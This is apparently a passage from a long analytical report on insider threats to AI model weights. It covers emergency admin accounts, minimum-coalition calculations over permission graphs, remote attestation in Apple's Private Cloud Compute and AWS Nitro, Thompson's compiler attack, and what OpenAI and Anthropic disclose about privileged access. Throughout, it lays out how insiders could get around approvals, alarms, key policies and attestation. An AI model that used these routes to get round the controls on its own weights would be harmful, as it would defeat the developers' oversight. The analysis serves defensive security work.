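In Entra, Global Administrators and Privileged Role Administrators can lengthen the maximum activation time, drop the approval requirement or turn off the notification emails. People who manage Conditional Access, Entra's rules about how and from where users may sign in, can remove the company's conditions for activation. Microsoft advises treating these people as highly privileged.

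A company can therefore have zero standing privilege among its ordinary staff accounts, but not in the system as a whole. Moving the power from eight people's accounts into one program is still worthwhile, because the program does one narrow job and doesn't open email attachments, and the company can log every role it grants. However, an attacker who takes over that one program could reach everything else.

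Attackers have already targeted companies that sell tools for administrator access. In December 2024, the US Treasury Department disclosed that Chinese state hackers had reached its systems through BeyondTrust, one such vendor. The attackers had compromised a key to BeyondTrust's remote support service (TechTarget, 2024). In February 2026, other attackers began exploiting a flaw in two BeyondTrust products that let them run code without signing in. They started within 24 hours after a working demonstration was published, according to SecurityWeek's *BeyondTrust Vulnerability Exploited in Ransomware Attacks*. These products connect staff to other machines and don't assign cloud roles, but an elevation service would also attract attackers because it provides administrator access.

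### Emergency accounts

A company that depends on an elevation service can lose control of its systems when the service fails. Microsoft lists several ways this can happen in Entra: an outage at another identity provider the company uses for sign-in, a phone network failure that blocks everyone's second factor, or the departure of the last active administrator. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* therefore treats emergency accounts as a first step. A company that introduces elevation and strict sign-in rules without them has no way to recover if it misconfigures either one.

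Microsoft recommends at least two emergency accounts, each with the Global Administrator role permanently active. It tells customers to exclude these accounts from any Conditional Access rule that could block a sign-in, such as one that requires a company-managed computer. A mistake in such a rule could lock out every administrator who could fix it, and would lock out the emergency accounts too if the rule applied to them.

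The accounts still need a second factor. Early advice exempted them, but Practical 365, a site for Microsoft administrators, explains that Microsoft's mandatory requirement now covers them. Microsoft recommends a security key or a certificate, and a different method from the one other administrators use, so that one failure doesn't disable both sets of accounts.

Microsoft advises keeping the credentials in fireproof safes in separate places. In 2024, it described customers who split a password into two or three parts, wrote each part on a separate piece of paper, and kept each paper in its own safe. No one can sign in with only one part, although each part reveals some of the password, unlike a share in Shamir's scheme. A company that uses a security key could put the key in one safe and its PIN in another. If one safe contains everything needed to sign in, anyone who can open it can become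 a Global Administrator without approval.

Practical 365 says the most common failure is a lack of testing. Companies lock the credentials away, then discover in a crisis that the account is disabled or expired. Microsoft recommends a drill at least every 90 days and after relevant staff changes. In the drill, authorized staff sign in, carry out an administrative task and check that the alarm goes off. The company should also change the safe combinations regularly and whenever someone who knows them leaves.

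Two emergency accounts add 17,520 privileged account-hours a year, over ten times the total for the eight eligible administrators. Each of those hours carries less risk, because nobody uses the accounts for daily work and the credentials stay in a safe. Account-hours don't reflect that difference, so a company shouldn't drop its emergency accounts to improve the figure.

### Who receives the alarm

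Legitimate use of an emergency account is so rare that a company can investigate every use. Microsoft's sample alarm goes off whenever someone signs in. An example alarm on Microsoft's community site checks every five minutes and also reports failed attempts, since they mean someone knows the account's name. After each alarm, a review team determines whether the cause was a drill, an emergency or misuse.

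An alarm doesn't prevent misuse of the account, because five minutes is enough time to create another administrator. It protects the company mainly by making a potential wrongdoer expect to get caught, and that depends on who receives the alert. Microsoft's sample instructions suggest naming the notification "Notify Global Administrator". Alerting the Global Administrators works well if an outsider has stolen the credentials. But if a Global Administrator has taken them from the safe, the message goes to her and her closest colleagues, and she can tell them it was a drill. She may also be able to edit the alarm before she uses the account.

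The alarm should go to someone whom the account's user can't instruct, dismiss or sign in as. At the example company, the security team doesn't meet this test if the chief executive orders an identity administrator to open the safe. An outside auditor could receive the alarm on a phone that the company doesn't manage, check it against a schedule of drills fixed in advance, and report any unscheduled sign-in to the board. The auditor would also need to compare what happened during each drill with the planned steps, because a scheduled drill is the easiest time to misuse the account without raising suspicion.

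## The argument that someone must hold this power

Each safeguard described so far leaves somebody able to undo it. Someone can remove a permission boundary, edit the program that counts approvals, or open the safe that contains the emergency account's credentials. The pattern suggests a general argument that no company can do without super-administrators:

1. A working organization must be able to change its access rules.
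2. Whoever can change those rules can obtain any permission.
3. The ability to change them always rests with some person or group.
4. Therefore, someone always has the power of a super-administrator.

"Someone" could mean one person acting alone or several people who have to act together. The difference matters because an AI developer is much more likely to employ one dishonest administrator than three who would conspire.

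### Whether the rules have to stay changeable

Staff join, leave and change jobs, so a company that couldn't update its access rules would soon be in trouble. Suppose it permanently fixes a list of three people, any two of whom can approve changes, and each has a 15 percent chance of leaving in any year. The chance that too few remain to approve any change is 33 percent after three years and 58 percent after five.

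The premise is true of a company's access rules taken together, but not of every rule, because a company can freeze individual ones. In S3 Object Lock's compliance mode, for example, no employee can be given permission to delete a log file early. The only way to delete it early is to close the whole account.

Freezing a rule makes its mistakes permanent too. *Reflections on trusting distributed trust* (Dauterman, Fang and colleagues, 2022) looks at companies that protect customers' cryptocurrency by splitting each signing key among several hardware modules. Such a company can lock itself out of its own machines so that a later intruder can't misuse its access, but then it can't fix bugs or install updates. A developer deciding whether to seal a program into secure hardware faces the same choice.

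Freezing therefore suits simple rules that the company has tested and that expire on a set date. A training cluster's access rules are a poor candidate because the people and software they cover change all the time.

### Whether changing the rules gives access to everything

A person who controls one system's rules can obtain every permission only if that system controls all the others. Dauterman and colleagues describe a system in which two servers collect statistics about the Firefox browser and compute totals without revealing any individual's data. Firefox runs one server, and ISRG, the organization behind the free certificate service Let's Encrypt, runs the other. Each server can have its own super-administrator, but neither administrator can read an individual's data alone.

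Dividing authority within one company is harder. Dauterman and colleagues consider a developer who splits users' secret keys among machines at several cloud providers. The developer administers all the machines, so a thief with the developer's credentials can collect every piece. *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* (Liu, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2025) rejects similar setups in which one administrator controls all the servers. It adds that if both parties rent machines in the same cloud data center, a malicious employee of the provider could read the memory of both.

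AWS recommends a stronger separation for backups. A customer can create a second cloud organization for recovery, with approvers who sign in through a different vendor's identity provider. Then an intruder who takes over the main organization can't block access to the backups. But if the example company's four identity administrators ran both identity providers, any of them could still get into both organizations.

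Dividing this power also slows work. ISRG found that even debugging required coordination across organizations with no common release process, and Meta at first needed months to add each new advertiser to a system that splits a computation between Meta and the advertiser. An AI developer could accept such delays for its logs and backups, but probably not for the machines its researchers use every day.

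How separate two systems are also depends on whom the company is worried about. Having two teams run separate systems can protect the company against a dishonest engineer on either team, but much less against a chief executive who can give orders to both.

### Whether the power has to rest with one person

The argument's third premise allows for a group, so its conclusion must too. In Saltzer and Schroeder's hierarchy, the chain of people who can change each other's permissions stops at the top, but the top doesn't have to be a single person. For example, the officers who help sign the internet's root records can't use the key without several others.

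A defender of the argument could reply that every such group starts with an individual. Someone creates the cloud account, installs the cluster and picks the approvers before any approval rule exists. Dauterman and colleagues found this weakness in the cryptocurrency companies they surveyed, whose systems are secure only if the company set them up honestly, which customers can't check.

One person may hold this power at the start, but she can give it up later. The approvers could watch her delete her credentials and then check that she has no other way in. The check is the harder step because she built the system and knows it better than they do.

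Some person or group can therefore change any rule that can still change, so the smallest coalition able to do it has at least one member. It doesn't follow that one person is enough. The number needed depends on how the company has arranged its systems, and the company can work it out.

### Defining the minimum coalition

In *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026) define the smallest groups that can cause a particular action. They count routes through updates, recovery procedures and overrides as well as the normal route. In a protocol from the security company where they work, the normal route needs five separately controlled parties, but a route that involves replacing a certificate needs only three.

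A graph can represent all these routes. It has a point for each person and each permission, where "permission" includes abilities such as controlling a mailbox or signing in as a colleague. An arrow from u to v means u can contribute to obtaining v. Each permission v has a threshold t(v), the number of incoming arrows needed to obtain it. Most thresholds are 1. A change that needs two of three approvals has three incoming arrows and a threshold of 2.

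Let X be a coalition, meaning a set of people who cooperate, and R(X) the set of everything they can reach. To find R(X):

1. Start with the people in X.
2. Add each permission v that has at least t(v) arrows from points already in the set.
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to add.

The minimum coalition for a permission v is then

m(v) = the smallest |X| for which v is in R(X)

where |X| is the number of people in X. If no coalition can obtain v, as with a frozen rule, m(v) is infinite. For a whole system, the minimum coalition is the size of the smallest X that can reach every permission anyone can obtain.

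Adding an arrow to the graph can make R(X) larger but never smaller, so it can only lower m(v) or leave it unchanged. If a company forgets a route, it may therefore overestimate how many people an abuse would take, but the omission can't make it underestimate that number.

### The calculation at the example company

Suppose the example company removes everyone's administrator role in its management account. A small program there makes changes once two of three approvers agree, and changes to the program or its list of approvers need the same approval. The root user remains, and two other people keep its password and second-factor device.

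At first, the approvers sign in through the identity provider. As with the three-of-five rule earlier, any of the four identity administrators can impersonate enough approvers to approve her own change, and so control the management account alone.

AWS's *Set up Multi-party approval* strongly recommends an external identity provider to keep administrators of AWS's own sign-in service from posing as approvers, but the external provider's administrators may still be able to pose as them. AWS allows only one identity source for approvals, so a customer can't solve this by giving each approver a different provider.

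The example company next gives each approver a security key and registers it directly with the program. Identity administrators can no longer approve anything, and controlling the account now takes at least two people instead of one. Leaving email recovery aside, four pairs can do it: any two of the three approvers, or the two people who keep the root password and device.

The keys must also come from independent sources. *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* (2026) points out that separate identities don't create separate trust domains if they depend on the same authority. If one engineer ran the service that issued all three approvers' keys, she could issue working keys to herself, and the minimum coalition would still be one person.

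Including the registrar and the other email recovery routes described earlier adds several ways to become root:

```
mailbox:        IT manager, or any identity administrator
phone:          finance manager
password:       its keeper, or mailbox
second factor:  its keeper, or mailbox + phone
root:           password + second factor
control:        root, or two of three approvers
```

Five people can get into the mailbox, and each of them needs help from either the finance manager or the person who keeps the device. This adds ten pairs to the four above. The smallest coalition is still two people, but there are now 14 such pairs. Mail staff and the help desk would add more.

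The result also depends on the finance manager being the only person who controls the phone number. If the IT manager also runs the company's phone contract, he may be able to move the number to his own phone, in which case he needs nobody's help. The company can prevent this by having AWS disable the phone substitute. If it also moves the root user's email to a separate domain and mailbox with its own custodian, only five pairs remain.

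| Arrangement | Minimum coalition | Who can control the management account |
|---|---|---|
| Approvers sign in through the identity provider | 1 | Any of four identity administrators |
| Approvers have independent keys, email recovery left out | 2 | Four pairs |
| The same, with email recovery included | 2 | 14 pairs |
| The same, but the IT manager also controls the phone number | 1 | The IT manager |
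| Phone substitute disabled, separate domain for root email | 2 | Five pairs |

An officer of the company might also regain the account by sending identity documents to AWS Support. Wu and colleagues would count AWS as a member of the coalition, along with the officer, because they treat an outside service as a participant if it can still refuse. This route therefore takes at least two parties, one outside the company.

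None of these changes stops an identity administrator from joining the research engineers' group and reading the weights, so the minimum coalition for reading them is one person in every row of the table. A company should therefore calculate the minimum coalition separately for each action it wants to restrict.

### Why no algorithm can check every system

The example company's graph is small and doesn't change during the calculation. In a real system, people can create new accounts, roles and programs, each of which adds points and arrows to the graph. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's proof that no algorithm can check every access system relies on the ability to create new things like these.

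The Turing machine that their table imitates reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. Each user in the table represents one cell of the tape and owns the next user, which puts the cells in order. The rights a user has over itself represent the symbol in that cell and, at the machine's current position, the state the machine is in. For a tape that reads W, X, Y, with the machine at the second cell in state q, the table looks like this:

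| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **User 1** | W | own | |
| **User 2** | | X, q | own |
| **User 3** | | | Y, end |

Suppose the machine's rule for state q and symbol X is to replace X with V, move left and switch to state p. The matching command deletes X and q from User 2's entry, adds V there, and adds p to User 1's entry. If the machine moves right from the last cell, a command creates User 4.

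Predicting whether a right will appear therefore means predicting whether the machine will reach its final state, which no algorithm can always do. Harrison and colleagues also proved that, for at least one fixed set of commands, no algorithm gives the right answer for every starting table.

If nobody can create new users or files, the number of possible tables is finite, so an algorithm can always find the answer. But the problem is then complete for polynomial space, which means every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. A real computer's limited memory also makes the question answerable in principle, but doesn't make it easy to answer.

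A company may still be able to prove something about its own system. Harrison and colleagues compared the problem to ambiguity in the grammars of programming languages. No algorithm can detect ambiguity in every grammar, but people can prove that a particular grammar is unambiguous.

Li and Tripunitara's *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control* calls it a myth that, whenever owners decide who may use their files, the question of whether a user could ever gain a given permission is undecidable. The paper gives an algorithm for the Graham-Denning scheme, one of the earliest such designs. Its running time grows with the cube of the input size, so a system twice as large takes up to about eight times as long.

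They also correct the 1976 paper's advice to delete trusted users before the analysis. A trusted user won't start a harmful change, but someone else may be able to use her as an intermediary. If an auditor deleted the identity administrators from the example company's graph, the analysis would miss any route by which a help desk employee could take over one of their accounts.

### Take-grant and the number of conspirators

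Researchers responded to the 1976 result by studying systems with a few fixed rules. The best-known example is the take-grant model, which has four:

- **Take:** a user with the "take" right over an account can copy any right that account has.
- **Grant:** a user with the "grant" right over an account can give it any right she has.
- **Create:** a user can create a new account or file and give herself rights over it.
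- **Remove:** a user can give up rights she has.

An algorithm can determine, in time proportional to the size of the graph, whether a right can spread from one account to another, even though users can create new accounts. The difficulty that Harrison and colleagues found therefore comes from combining account creation with arbitrary commands, and a system with simpler rules can avoid it.

*Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) calculates how many people have to cooperate before someone gains a right. Suppose an engineer can read the weights and can grant rights to a shared service account, and a contractor can take rights from that account. The engineer grants the account permission to read the weights, and the contractor takes it. Both have to act, so the number of conspirators is two. If the contractor could take rights directly from the engineer's account,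 the number would be one.

To find this number in a larger system, Snyder works out which accounts each user can reach through takes and grants. He then links two users if one can leave a right where the other can pick it up. The shortest chain of linked users must start with someone who can get the right from an account that already has it and end with someone who can deliver it to its recipient. The number of users in that chain is the smallest number of conspirators.

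Snyder's count is an early version of the minimum coalition, but each of the four rules needs only one person to act. The model cannot directly represent a requirement that two of three people approve a change, so the graph for the example company needs thresholds.

Snyder left open how to identify conspirators afterward, since they can remove the rights they used. Bishop (1996), in *Conspiracy and Information Flow in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, extended the counting of conspirators to the flow of information and used the result to narrow down who could have taken part in a theft. *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a doctoral thesis, applied the model to an existing computer system and concluded that it can reveal real security flaws if it is extended somewhat.

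### Checking a real company

A company with 1,000 employees has 1,000 coalitions of one person, 499,500 of two and about 166 million of three. Computing R(X) for one coalition is quick once the graph exists, so a computer can test every person and every pair. The number grows rapidly for larger coalitions, but a developer mainly needs to find the small ones.

For larger coalitions, the problem can be much harder. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, proves that checking that no k − 1 users together have every permission for a task is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases. Many companies try to meet this requirement by forbidding any one person from holding certain roles together. Checking whether such rules are sufficient is equally hard in the worst case, but the paper shows how to translate the question into a form that a satisfiability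 solver can process, and this type of program often works well in practice.

A graph of current permissions can also miss what people did with permissions they no longer have. Li and colleagues give the example of Bob, who orders goods, loses permission to place orders and then gains permission to authorize payments. He can now authorize payment for his own order, although he never had both permissions at once. Parisel (2026), in *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities*, studied software accounts at a large Azure customer and found lasting patterns of escalation that a snapshot doesn't show. A company should therefore repeat the check when permissions change and include permissions that people had recently.

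If an auditor finds that the minimum coalition is one, the result is easy to verify, because the auditor can list the steps and someone else can check each one. A finding of two depends on the graph being complete, since adding one forgotten arrow could reduce the minimum to one. Wu and colleagues don't claim that their method finds every hidden power. Software can collect many of the arrows from cloud policies and group memberships, but someone has to ask who runs the phone contract, who has the registrar login and who can open the safes.

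## Systems built without operator access, and whom they still trust

A cluster administrator at the example company can read the model weights by altering or inspecting a program that uses them. To prevent this, some cloud systems leave out remote logins, debugging tools and the other ways an administrator normally gets into a running machine. She can still switch the machine off, but if the design works, she can't see what it is processing.

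Anyone who sends secrets to such a machine needs evidence that it really works this way. Remote attestation supplies some of that evidence.

### How remote attestation works

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer whose memory the hardware closes off from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), debugging features are also disabled inside it, and it can produce a signed statement of the code it is running. Suppose a server holds the key to an encrypted file and should give it only to an approved program:

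1. The hardware computes a hash of the software that the machine loads. This hash is the measurement, m.
2. The program creates a key pair and keeps the private key in its protected memory.
3. The hardware signs m together with the program's public key, p.
4. The server checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware and that m is in A, its set of approved measurements.
5. If both checks pass, the server encrypts the file's key with p and sends it.

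If an administrator changes one line of the program, m changes and the server refuses. If she intercepts the reply to the genuine program, she can't decrypt it without the private key.

The protection depends on the set A, because anyone who can add a measurement to it can have the key sent to their own program.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. The servers have to decrypt each request so the model can process it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that staff at ordinary cloud services can often use a remote shell during an outage, and that it is very hard to limit what they do with it.

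Apple's servers have no remote shell and no general-purpose logging. Only logs and metrics that Apple has specified in advance can leave the machine. Every program needs Apple's signature, and nobody can load more code while the server is running. The server discards the keys to its data volume at each restart, so anything stored there becomes unreadable.

The user's device performs the attestation check, encrypting a request only for servers whose measurements appear in a public log. Apple promises to publish the matching software within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if an update replaces it. A harmful release could therefore run for weeks before outside researchers could inspect it, although Apple couldn't later remove it from the log without detection.

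One outside party operates a relay that hides users' internet addresses from Apple, and another observes the checks on new servers when they reach the data center. Each device encrypts its request so that only a few servers can read it, and the system that selects those servers doesn't know who the user is. Someone who took over one server would get a small share of requests but couldn't choose which users they came from.

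In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centers, using Intel processors, NVIDIA chips and Google's security chip. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, attestation for components that could leak user data relies on at least two independent vendors, so one dishonest vendor shouldn't be able to forge it alone. But Apple alone still decides which software its devices will trust, so the second vendor's signature offers no protection if Apple's signers approve a harmful program.

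### What outsiders found in Private Cloud Compute

In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) tested how the service checks that a device may use it. A device holds one long-lived token and a batch of single-use tokens derived from it. They found that a "single-use" token worked for two to five requests, and that Apple's servers accepted tokens from two different Macs together, although Apple's documentation describes a check that the tokens match.

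The servers also skipped a signature check that appears in Apple's published source code, so someone who had read only the code would have been wrong about what the servers did. None of this let the researchers read anyone's requests, and an attacker would still need a valid single-use token. The researchers also confirmed that the model's answers didn't depend on earlier requests, as Apple promises.

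A more serious flaw was in the software that sets up each server as it starts. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the flaw let an attacker write files as root and undermined the system's privacy guarantees. The researcher found it in the test environment Apple provides, and Apple paid $150,000. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the official record, describes the attacker as someone "in a privileged network position" and lists the release that fixed the flaw.

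The discovery supports Apple's decision to publish its software, since an outsider found a flaw that Apple had missed. Attestation couldn't have caught the flaw, because the vulnerable program was the approved one and its measurement was correct.

In *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, Husain and Nguyen (2026) built a test system to show that even a program without such a flaw can pass attestation and misuse data. Two photo-processing servers, both running approved software, passed the same checks and returned identical files for 27 photographs. The client had no way to tell that one server also kept about 48 kilobytes of data from a machine-learning calculation, enough to reconstruct the calculation's 64-by-64-pixel input almost perfectly.

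The researchers did not test Apple's servers and do not claim that Apple keeps such data. Their two programs had different measurements, so an inspector could have compared them and found the extra code. The experiment shows that attestation needs such an inspector, because it establishes only which program is running, not what that program does.

Apple has also commissioned an independent audit of its controls over the system that provisions these servers. An auditor can examine staff procedures, which a measurement of the software doesn't cover.

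### Amazon's Nitro System

Nitro is the hardware and software underneath AWS's virtual machines, which customers rent to run their programs. AWS states that no person or system can log in to the underlying machines or read a virtual machine's memory. AWS staff, including those with the highest privileges, do maintenance through a limited set of logged commands that can't reach customer data. Liguori writes in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that there is no equivalent of a "root" user.

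AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to examine these claims in late 2022, and the firm found no gaps in the design that would compromise them. Redford (2023), in *Public Report*, calls the work an architecture review, and such a review can't establish that every machine in AWS's data centers matches the design.

One of the claims that NCC Group examined is that the machines run only tested and signed software, which an authorized deployment service installs, and that no employee can install code directly. AWS can therefore still change what the machines do, but through a release process instead of an administrator with root access acting alone. The protection depends on how many people it would take to get a harmful change through that process.

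Nitro keeps out AWS's staff but not the customer's. An administrator at the example company could still log in to the company's virtual machines and read the weights. AWS offers Nitro Enclaves for this problem. These are isolated environments that support attestation and that the customer's own operators can't enter.

AWS has since added mathematical proofs for part of the system. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a small component that controls all access to virtual machines' memory. The proofs show that it keeps each machine's data private while the machine starts, runs and shuts down, in every situation they cover, including untested ones. They assume that there are no errors in the hardware or in the compiler, which translates source code into processor instructions.

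Hardware doesn't always meet that assumption. In *Rain*, Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues used a processor flaw known since 2018 to read an encryption key from another virtual machine on Google Cloud. The attack took about 15 hours on average, and the victim machine was their own. On AWS, the same method exposed only non-sensitive data from the host, because Nitro keeps customers' data out of the part of memory the researchers could reach. CyberScoop notes that Amazon sponsored some of the research. Google and Amazon have both deployed a fix. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes another processor flaw, ÆPIC Leak, that an attacker could use to forge attestations without physical access to the machine.

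### Releasing the weights only to an approved program

The example company could use attestation to protect its weights. It would encrypt them and keep the decryption key in the cloud provider's key service, with a rule that only a program with the right measurement may use the key. AWS's key service supports such rules and encrypts its reply so that only the attested program can read it.

Several routes described earlier would then stop working for this copy of the weights. An identity administrator who joined the research engineers' group could download the file but not decrypt it. A cluster administrator could start a program under the training jobs' service account, but the program's measurement would not match the expected value.

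The rule is an ordinary access policy. If a customer doesn't write one, AWS's default gives the account that owns the key full access to it, including decryption, and lets the account's administrators grant that access. Anjuna's *Updating the KMS policy to authorize AWS Nitro Enclaves*, documentation from an enclave software vendor, warns that any administrator of the account's access policies can then bypass the attestation requirement. To prevent this, the customer has to remove the default and restrict who can edit the key's policy.

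A system built without operator access also has to account for every other copy of the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that an insecure backup can defeat its protections. For models with dangerous capabilities, they suggest that a developer may want to seal off the weights from the start of training, so that even the developer can't access them directly.

Large models add a hardware problem, because they run on accelerators separate from the main processor. Some accelerators, such as NVIDIA's H100, can themselves serve as trusted execution environments. But a large model may be spread over many accelerators, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design does not cover the security of the connections between them.

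### Who approves the next measurement

The serving program needs security fixes and new features, and each update changes its measurement. Someone has to approve the new one, so the argument that someone must hold this power applies here too. The minimum coalition for reading the weights is

m = min(a, b, c, d)

where

- a is the number of people needed to approve a new measurement
- b is the number needed to change the key's policy
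- c is the number needed to slip code into the program before the approvers see its measurement
- d is the number needed to get an unencrypted copy somewhere else.

Suppose the company requires three of five people to approve a measurement or change the key's policy, so a = b = 3. If one engineer runs the machine that compiles the program, she can add code after the reviewers have read the source, and c = 1. If the training cluster still has an unencrypted copy, d = 1 as well. One person can get around the three-person rule until the company fixes both problems.

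Even with m = 1, the design makes theft harder to hide. An identity administrator can join a group for ten minutes and leave again. Under attestation, a thief who goes through the approval process must get a harmful program's measurement approved. If the company publishes measurements and keeps the programs, as Apple does, investigators can examine that program years later.

### Whether research and training can work this way

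Attestation suits serving a model because very little changes while the model is running. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a way to hide weights in a chip's memory, points out that the weights in use stay the same across millions of requests. It leaves training for future work, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic also exclude training from their design.

Researchers change their code constantly. If 200 researchers each run five new versions a day, the company has 1,000 measurements to approve daily. If two reviewers each spend ten minutes on every version, the reviews take about 333 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 42 people. The reviewers would probably start approving versions without reading them.

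The company could instead approve one general program that runs whatever script a researcher gives it. The program's measurement would be the same whichever script it ran, so it couldn't be used to detect a script that copies the weights.

A more promising approach is to let researchers run any code inside a sealed environment and restrict what comes out. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) includes such limited channels among the elements of confidential computing for AI. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. If the environment lets out 10 gigabytes a day, copying the whole model takes at least 200 days. The limit does much less to protect a research idea that fits in an email, does nothing to stop someone from sabotaging the model inside the environment, and still needs someone to administer it.

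According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company's candidate projects in February 2026 included a study of whether it could use confidential computing throughout model research and development, and a pilot in which staff would work with models only through an interface, without direct access to the weights. Neither was among the two projects it had started by April.

### Anthropic's two prototypes

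For its first project, Anthropic chose to prototype its main workflows under extreme security, including isolated networks. In May, Anthropic (2026) wrote that early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years. It also postponed the first phase from May to September so that staff could work on more immediate security improvements.

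On October 19, Anthropic reported that it had broadly achieved the project's aims. It had built test environments, run workloads in them to find out how much the environments would reduce productivity, and looked at which systems would take longest to adapt to working without outside connections. It had not concentrated on physical security. It has started using some of the controls and plans to move inference (running finished models) into isolated environments soon.

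Anthropic published no figure for the lost productivity, so other developers can't use this account to estimate how much they would lose through isolation. Anthropic announced a near-term plan for inference but none for research or training, which fits the view that systems with stable software are easier to isolate.

The second project, which Anthropic now calls inference verification, checks that a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights. The prototype runs on the systems that serve real requests, which is better evidence of feasibility than a small simulation. While building it, Anthropic began signing all its internal traffic of tokens, the units of text that pass to and from its models. The signatures caught one very rare, harmless fault.

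Such a check could expose an administrator who swapped the tested model for an altered one, but it would not stop her from copying the weights. It also depends on the people who control the signing keys, the checking program and the record of which weights are correct. Catching a harmless fault is limited evidence about how the system would perform against a person trying to avoid detection.

### Thompson's compiler argument

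Before approving a measurement, a careful reviewer might read the program's source code. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained why this isn't enough in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A processor runs the compiler's output, not the source code, and the compiler is itself a program that an earlier compiler produced. Thompson described a compiler with two hidden changes:

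- When it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password.
- When it compiles a new version of the compiler, it adds both changes to that version.

Once this compiler is in use, its author can delete the changes from its source code. Each new compiler will still contain them, and so will every password program it produces, but reading the source of either program won't reveal them.

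Attestation doesn't solve this problem, because the hardware measures the compiler's output. If a tampered compiler had added code to the example company's serving program, all five approvers could act honestly and still approve a program that leaks the weights.

With reproducible builds, the same source always produces an identical program, so several people can compile it on separate machines and compare the results. This would reveal code that an engineer added on the company's build machine, but not code inserted by a tampered compiler that everyone uses. Checking against a second, independently written compiler can expose that too, unless someone has tampered with both in the same way.

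Dittmar and colleagues found that Apple's builds are not reproducible, so outsiders can't confirm that the published source matches the programs on its servers. They can inspect the published programs directly without having to trust Apple's compiler. This is slow, partly because the programs lack labels that would help a reader. Thompson warned that tampering becomes harder to detect at lower levels, such as the instructions built into a processor, and inspecting programs doesn't check those levels.

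### Residual trust in each design

| Design | Chip makers | Who runs the machines | Who approves the software | Who could expose a harmful change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private Cloud Compute in Apple's data centers | Apple | Apple | Apple | Researchers who inspect the published software and log |
| Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud | Intel, NVIDIA, Google | Google | Apple | The same researchers |
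| Nitro | AWS and the processor's maker | AWS | AWS | AWS's own auditors and any outside reviewers it admits |
| Attested weights at the example company | Makers of the processors and accelerators | The cloud provider, which also runs the key service | The company's approvers and build engineers | An outside witness, if the company appoints one |

Users of Private Cloud Compute also rely on the relay's operator not to share their internet addresses with Apple.

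The chip maker is the hardest of these parties to check. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* observes that nothing in the protocol stops a manufacturer and a spy agency from colluding to produce valid attestations for a fake environment. A key service would accept the fake environment and send it the key that decrypts the weights, though this wouldn't necessarily let them decrypt what a genuine machine is already processing.

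Using several vendors can reduce or increase this risk. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that Google's first AI chip for confidential computing relies on AMD processors in the host machine. Customers therefore have to trust AMD as well as Google. Suppose each of two vendors has a 1 percent chance of being corrupt, independently of the other. The risk is 0.01 percent if forging an attestation takes both vendors, but 1.99 percent, almost twice the risk of using one vendor, if either alone can expose the data.

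## What AI developers have disclosed about their most privileged staff

Working out the minimum coalitions for the example company required knowing every administrator, approver and recovery route. Outsiders don't have this information about real AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have each described how employees get access to model weights, but not who runs the systems that grant it.

### OpenAI's architecture in 2024

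OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes the company's research supercomputers as of June that year, and OpenAI may have changed them since. They ran on Microsoft's Azure, with Entra for sign-in and Kubernetes to manage jobs. Kubernetes roles limited what each person and program could do, and admission rules set a security baseline for every program. The network blocked outgoing traffic to any address OpenAI hadn't approved.

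OpenAI had also built its own elevation service, AccessManager. A researcher who needed to open the storage that held sensitive weights would go through three steps:

1. She searched for the storage, and GPT-4 suggested a role that would give her access to it. OpenAI added this step so that people would stop asking for broader roles than they needed.
2. AccessManager sent her request to the approvers named in the policy for that storage. Sensitive weights required multi-party approval, though OpenAI didn't give the number of approvers.
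3. Her access ended after a set period unless she renewed it.

Changes to the code that configured the infrastructure also needed multi-party approval. An automated system then reapplied the approved configuration, usually several times a day. If an administrator changed a setting by hand, the next run would undo the change, provided the configuration covered that setting. If the system ran every six hours, a change made at a random moment would last three hours on average, which may be long enough to read a file.

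These are the same layers as in the earlier sections, so a Global Administrator, a cluster administrator or an engineer who maintained AccessManager might have been able to bypass its approvals. OpenAI may have closed or monitored these routes. It wrote that it had other detection controls and was withholding the details. But none of these roles appears in its account, so readers can't tell whether the approval rule applied to the people who held them.

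OpenAI also allowed exceptions, with other controls to compensate, because research sometimes required quick changes to the infrastructure. It didn't say how many exceptions there were or who could approve them.

### OpenAI's later framework

OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for AI models. It has less technical detail than the 2024 account. For unreleased weights, it lists encryption, continuous monitoring, multi-factor authentication, multi-party approval and detailed logging. To counter insider threats, OpenAI screens and trains its employees and contractors and monitors for unusual activity inside the company. The company also uses outside assessments, including penetration tests and security audits.

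Approvals and logs have the weaknesses described earlier when used against a super-administrator. Monitoring for unusual activity is also weak against her, because assigning one more role doesn't look unusual if she assigns 20 on a typical day.

OpenAI calls the list non-exhaustive, so it may have unpublished controls on administrators. The framework doesn't mention administrators, root users or AccessManager. It also doesn't specify which attackers the security should withstand, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI considers itself protected against its most privileged staff.

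### Anthropic's two-party control

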